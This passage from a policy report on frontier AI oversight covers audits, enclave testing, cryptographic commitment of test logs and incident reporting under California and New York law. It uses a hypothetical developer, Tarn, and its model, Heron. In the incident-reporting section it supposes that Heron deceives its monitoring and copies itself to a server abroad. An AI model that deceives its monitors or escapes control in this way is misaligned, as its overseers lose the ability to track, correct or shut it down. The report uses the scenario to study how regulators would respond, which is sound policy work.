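Outside checks also face a shortage of people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI, according to its contributors' notes. These moves don't imply that anyone behaved badly, but they do mean that an auditor may be assessing a future employer. Accountants face the same risk, so they have to wait a year before taking certain senior jobs at a company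 they audited. OpenAI's protocols for assessors also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

A fund like Gujarat's would suit AI fairly well. Large developers would pay into it, and a public body would assign the auditors. If a thorough audit took ten people one year and cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. The public body would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and developers would want a right to object to an auditor who also works for a rival.

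### Audits that governments require

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. New York's lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, but StateScoop reported in November 2026 on a proposal known as "RAISE Act 2.0" that would rely on state-licensed auditors.

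The federal government wants auditors in place sooner. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard. The commitments are voluntary, whereas Illinois will legally require its audit.

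An auditor needs a standard, because an audit compares what a company did with what it should have done. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, such as those on when a sale counts as revenue. For AI, the obvious standard is the developer's own published framework. An auditor can check a promised number of testing hours against contracts, timesheets and test logs, but has little to check if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing.

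A hospital might then read that Tarn had "passed an independent audit" and conclude that Heron was safe, when the auditor had established only that Tarn kept a vague promise. Every published audit should therefore state the standard used, what the auditor had access to and which questions it couldn't answer. Casper and colleagues also concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

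A yearly audit is too infrequent for judging each model, since a developer may release several between audits. It is better suited to checking whether the developer consistently runs the tests it promised before every release and follows up on failures. The auditor could pick two releases at random and trace each one from the first test to the decision to launch.

Licensing auditors would give the state some control over who checks developers' claims. The state could require certain qualifications, ban auditors from consulting for the same developer, and withdraw the licence of a firm that approved false claims. This would make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor. Strict requirements could leave almost nobody eligible, at least in the first few years, while loose ones could give weak firms an official endorsement. The state could start with provisional licences and have a second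 auditor repeat a sample of the work.

### Running tests in a secure enclave

Some claims can be checked without showing the secrets to anyone. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from whoever operates the machine. Suppose a government biologist wants to test Heron on secret questions about pathogens without showing them to Tarn, and Tarn doesn't want to give her Heron's weights. Both load their material into the enclave in encrypted form, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the scores they agreed to share.

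The enclave also produces a signed record of the program that ran and the fingerprint of the model it used. A regulator can compare that fingerprint with the one in the registry. If they match, the regulator knows that this version of Heron got that score on those questions.

This relies on the chip being secure, which is less certain than it may appear. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from several leading manufacturers' enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs the test in its own data centre. A neutral site would be safer, but someone would have to run it. The score also has the usual limits of test results, and the signed record doesn't show which version of Heron customers are using.

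Enclaves work best for automated tests with a fixed scoring method. Human red-teamers need to read each answer before deciding what to try next, so the answers have to leave the enclave. For them, a locked room at the developer's office may be more practical. The tester can see everything but can't take it away, and a contract makes her liable if she reveals it.

### Committing to a test log

Auditors often arrive months after the tests, when a developer has had time to alter its records. A cryptographic commitment is an inexpensive way to prevent undetected changes. It lets the developer lock in a document's contents on a certain date without showing the document to anyone.

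The method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces a 256-bit code, normally written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code. Suppose Tarn finishes repeating its malicious-code tests on 12 March 2026, four days before it releases Heron.

1. Tarn saves the log of all 400 attempts, including the 2 failures, as one file.
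2. It generates a random 256-bit number and places it in front of the log.
3. It runs SHA-256 on the combined file and sends the resulting code to the regulator, which records the date.
4. Tarn keeps the log and the random number. The regulator can't work out either of them from the code.
5. In August, after the hospital incident, an auditor bound by confidentiality asks Tarn for both. She joins them in the same order, runs SHA-256 and compares her result with the regulator's record.

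If the codes match, she is reading the log exactly as it stood on 12 March. Tarn would have needed two different files with the same code to swap in a cleaner log later. The best known general method for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts. A computer making 10^18 attempts a second would need around ten trillion years.

The random number stops people from working out the hashed sentence by guessing. Suppose Tarn had hashed only the sentence "Heron failed in 2 of 400 attempts". A rival who knew the wording could hash the sentence with every number from 0 to 400 in place of the 2 and see which code matched, which would take a laptop a fraction of a second. With the random number in front, the rival would also have to guess that number, which has 2^256 possible values.

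The match proves that nobody altered the log after Tarn filed the code. It doesn't prove that the log was true, because Tarn could have invented all 400 attempts beforehand. It also doesn't prove that the log was complete, because Tarn could have run several batches and filed only the best. If Heron's true failure rate were 0.5 percent, a batch of 400 independent attempts would have a 13 percent chance of showing no failures (0.995^400). With five batches to choose from, Tarn would have about an even chance of filing a log with no failures.

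A regulator can make this kind of selection harder by requiring Tarn to commit to a test plan before starting, including the number of attempts, and then to show the auditor every log it has committed to. The auditor could also compare the logs with Tarn's computing records, which would show 2,000 attempts instead of 400. The rules should treat a lost log or random number as a violation, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could lose it deliberately.

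Tarn can also arrange the commitment so that an auditor sees only part of the log. It hashes each attempt separately with its own random number, then combines the hashes in pairs and repeats the pairing until one code remains. To check a single attempt, the auditor needs that entry, its random number and at most nine other hashes, because nine rounds of pairing cover up to 512 entries. A biosecurity official could verify one dangerous answer without receiving the other 399 entries.

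This is easy to do, because an ordinary computer can hash a large log in seconds and the regulator has to store only one short code. Any law that requires developers to keep test records could reasonably require a commitment too.

### Proving a fact about a hidden file

A zero-knowledge proof would let Tarn prove a statement about the log without showing the log to anyone, even an auditor. For example, Tarn could prove that the file behind its March commitment contains 400 attempts and that exactly 2 are marked as failures. The hospital itself could check the proof and would learn nothing else about the tests. It would still have to trust that Tarn had marked the failures correctly.

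The same mathematics can show that a particular answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint. A customer could use this to confirm that Tarn is supplying the version it tested and not a cheaper or less cautious one. Neither an enclave test nor a committed log can establish this. However, the proofs require a lot of computation. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, about a nineteenth of Heron's size. Checking an occasional answer this way may be practical, but checking ten million a day with that system would not have been.

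Zero-knowledge proofs also verify only the claims that someone thought to check. Tarn could have proved every figure in its log to the hospital, and the hospital would still have learned nothing about the live database. An auditor who spent an afternoon reading the log would probably have noticed that every test was a conversation.

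## What happens to the information after it is filed?

An incident report can reach the government as a few lines on a form, whereas auditors may spend weeks at a developer. Whether the report does any good depends on who reads it, whom they tell and what they can make the developer do.

Suppose that in June 2027 Tarn, by now a large frontier developer, discovers that Heron has deceived its monitoring and copied itself to a server abroad. Nobody has been hurt, but Tarn accepts that the deception clause applies. It reports to New York within 72 hours, to the EU's AI Office within five days and to California within 15 days.

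### Who reads the report?

In California, developers file with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The centre is part of the Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Budget Committee puts the office's proposed 2026–27 budget at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions. The budget covers work ranging from earthquake safety to grants for victims of crime. Analysts expected the AI duties to cost a few million dollars a year, which would be about a tenth of 1 percent of that budget.

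New York's DIGIT is much newer. It got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large frontier developers will pay the office's costs in proportionate shares, though the law doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. This funding should make it easier to hire experts, provided the state sets the shares high enough.

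The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people. Because they also write guidance and promote the use of AI, far fewer would be free to read Tarn's report.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cybersecurity Integration Center | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, in the European Commission |
| Staff | 1,914 positions in the whole emergency office | First full-time employee in September 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, for all the office's work |
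| Who can impose or seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration and unpaid shares | Commission |
| Power to order a model off the market | None that is clear | None in the RAISE Act | Yes |
| Yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | Not required |

Both states require officials to review what developers send, but neither statute explains what a review involves, sets a deadline for it or entitles the developer to a reply. Tarn's statement might read "model bypassed internal monitoring during routine use". A good reviewer would want Heron's logs, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to demand them. She could call one of the three contacts on Tarn's registration, whose job includes receiving such inquiries, but she might not get a full answer.

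According to AGORA's copy of the law, California's legislature wanted incident reports to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The law is weak on response. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that it needs specialised expertise to evaluate these incidents at all.

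The AI Office is better placed because it can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of Heron, and restrict or recall it. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 will also give national authorities seven days from a notification to take appropriate measures. A similar deadline would suit the American offices, even if it only required them to make a phone call.

### Who else gets a copy?

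California's statute lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's is broader and lets DIGIT send a report to any "other governmental entities", based on factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing danger. DIGIT must also consider sending the report to the state's attorney general (New York State Senate). For Heron's escape, the obvious recipients would be the police and the federal agencies that defend computer networks.

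Other states also have good reason to want a copy. If the escaped Heron attacked a hospital in Ohio, which has no frontier law, officials there might not know that New York already held a report on it. Narayan proposed in Lawfare in September that New York share such reports with other states over an existing platform for financial regulators, which would need no new legislation. The platform suits DIGIT, which is part of a financial regulator. Sharing would also help officials notice when a developer gives them different accounts, for example if Tarn described the escape to New York as a minor fault and to California as a loss of control.

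New York's wording seems broad enough to allow sharing reports with other states. California's list doesn't mention other states, so at first reports might go only from New York to California. DIGIT could settle the terms in its rules, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* includes "sharing plans and protocols" among the subjects DIGIT may consider.

Sharing reports with more offices makes leaks more likely. If each of fifty offices had a 1 percent yearly chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40 percent. A single shared platform would mean fewer copies, but one break-in could expose every report. State public-records laws could also force disclosure. New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own law, but it can't exempt a copy held in Ohio from Ohio's law.

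Most states don't need the full report. DIGIT could send all of them a short alert with Heron's version number and the signs of an attack, and let an official read the rest on the platform only if her state had a case. The platform could record each time somebody opened a file, which would discourage unnecessary browsing and help trace a leak.

### Can a developer file once instead of three times?

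Tarn has described one event to three offices, on different forms and to different deadlines. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) objected in January that parallel state laws on the same risks produce "more friction, not more coherence". New York then rewrote its law to match California's, so the two states now use the same definition and require the same four items. The second filing should take Tarn about an hour. The objection will be stronger if many more states pass their own laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share core priorities with the existing laws.

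Neither state accepts a report made to the other. Both may accept an equivalent federal system, and New York's law sets out how:

1. DIGIT adopts a regulation that names a federal law, rule or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. Tarn declares to DIGIT that it will follow the federal standard.
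3. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with New York's duty to report incidents, and failing to meet it counts as breaking New York's law.
4. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, DIGIT must withdraw its approval.

The third step matters most, because New York could still penalise Tarn if a federal agency chose not to. California's statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, starts with the same equivalence test. New York's arrangement covers only incident reports, so Tarn would still owe the state its quarterly summaries on internal use.

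So far there is no federal standard to name. A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). DIGIT would have to examine such a law closely, since a dangerous capability may never lead to an incident, and models with no capability their developers thought dangerous can still cause one.

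The White House wants fewer state laws. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, and an official complained to Spangler of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". Equivalence would address most of that complaint, because a company could follow one federal rule and send New York a copy of its filing. If the courts struck down the state laws before Congress replaced them, no American office would have a legal right to be told about Heron's escape.

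### How anonymous is an anonymous summary?

The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, the date California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives for the emergency office's first report to the legislature. Further reports are due every year after that. New York's reports start a year later and will also recommend changes to the law. Both states require the incident data to be anonymised and combined, and both exclude anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

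Anonymity does little to protect frontier developers because there are few of them. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large. The number has probably grown since, but Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expects New York's law to apply in practice to "a handful of major companies".

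When there are so few developers, the total alone can reveal who reported what. Suppose that only Tarn and one rival trained frontier models in 2027, and that the summary counts three incidents. Tarn knows that it reported two, so its rival must have reported the third. Any description of the incidents makes it even easier to identify who reported them.

Statistical agencies often deal with this by hiding small numbers, for example by printing "fewer than five". Here every number may be smaller than five, so readers would learn almost nothing from the summary.

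California's first summary may be nearly empty. An official at the emergency office told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold, and it is unclear whether the law required a report of any other incident in 2026. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that nothing serious met the definition or that companies didn't file. The office could make the figure more useful by adding how many submissions it judged not to qualify, how many came from the public and how many summaries on internal use it received. These totals would reveal very little about any one company.

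### Who punishes a company that doesn't comply?

In New York, DIGIT reads the reports and the attorney general sues. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit called ASSET to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, will lead it, and hiring is under way. The unit will depend on DIGIT to pass on suspicious reports. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, so a patient injured by Heron would have to rely on other laws.

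The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million in either state, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that barely counts as large. California's bill set the maximum at $10 million until late amendments reduced it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If Tarn thought it had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding an incident would be at most $100,000, which might be less than the cost of delaying a product by a day. Tarn would probably worry more about lawsuits and lost customers.

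New York's penalty clause, like California's, covers only large developers, so a start-up that failed to report an escaped model would break the law but could not be fined under it.

Enforcement also depends on someone finding the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

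For example, in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to assess every new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three risk tiers for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

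OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra that document's highest rating for cyber risk. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI published an unflattering rating. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older document doesn't assess. If OpenAI assigned tiers for loss of control, the law required it to summarise the results when it released the models. If it didn't assign them, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI could still argue that other published tests served the same purpose under a different name, and no court has decided the question. Three violations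 would cost it at most $3 million.

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's results against its promise without inside information because OpenAI had published both. Nobody outside government could check a confidential incident report this way, so the capacity of the offices that receive these reports matters even more.

### What if nothing was filed?

If Tarn's managers instead decide that Heron's escape didn't show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and file nothing, DIGIT has nothing to review and the annual summary leaves out the escape. The state is most likely to hear about it from an employee who disagrees.

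California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a failure to report an incident. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred, so she doesn't have to be right about the definition. But Tarn breaks the law only if it fails to report within the 15 days, and since reports are confidential, she may not know whether it filed one. The Institute for Law & AI expects this to encourage companies to tell their staff when they report an incident, which would be a useful side effect.

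Protection is narrower when the danger involves no violation of the law. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which means one that meets the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A member of Tarn's safety team would qualify, but a database engineer who saw the logs by chance might not. Even if a qualified employee comes forward, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

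Neither rule protects contractors, although developers often hire them for red-teaming. The bill originally covered them, but late amendments removed them. Companies that provide evaluations aren't covered either, so an embedded assessor would probably have to rely on her contract if a developer punished her for going to the state.

A company that retaliates against an employee faces a state fine of up to $10,000, while the maximum for breaking the rest of the law is 100 times higher. The employee's lawsuit is the greater deterrent, because she can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief their directors on the disclosures every quarter. These briefings would make it hard for Tarn's directors to claim later that nobody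 had told them about Heron.

Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments left too few people eligible for protection and the safeguards too weak. "Illusion" is too strong for employees who report a violation, but fair for contractors. New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors and reports of a substantial danger to even one person. In September, the state's attorney general reminded technology workers that they could use her office's whistleblower portal.

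### How could California run its law better?

Ziosi argues in a November study for the Carnegie Endowment that California's early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the state's approach for years. The dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers supports the point about detail, because the Midas Project could find the gap only after OpenAI had made a specific promise.

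The study calls for fuller incident reporting, stronger outside evaluation, and preparation for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces its successors. It regards the law as a first step that others should follow, which seems right because an office can't learn much from reports that companies rarely have to file.

Eight days later, the state proposed most of those changes. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and widen incident reporting. It should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who had called for a national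 registry in 2023. Two recently signed laws already prepare for more outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and might limit how much computing power companies can use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

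A shutdown power would change the purpose of incident reports, and the offices aren't ready for that. Officials can wait for the facts when all they can do is write an annual summary. To decide the same night whether to switch off Heron, they would need the logs, engineers who can read them and a list of the hospitals that would lose their scheduling software. Even then, the order would stop only the copies that Tarn controls, not the one on the server abroad.
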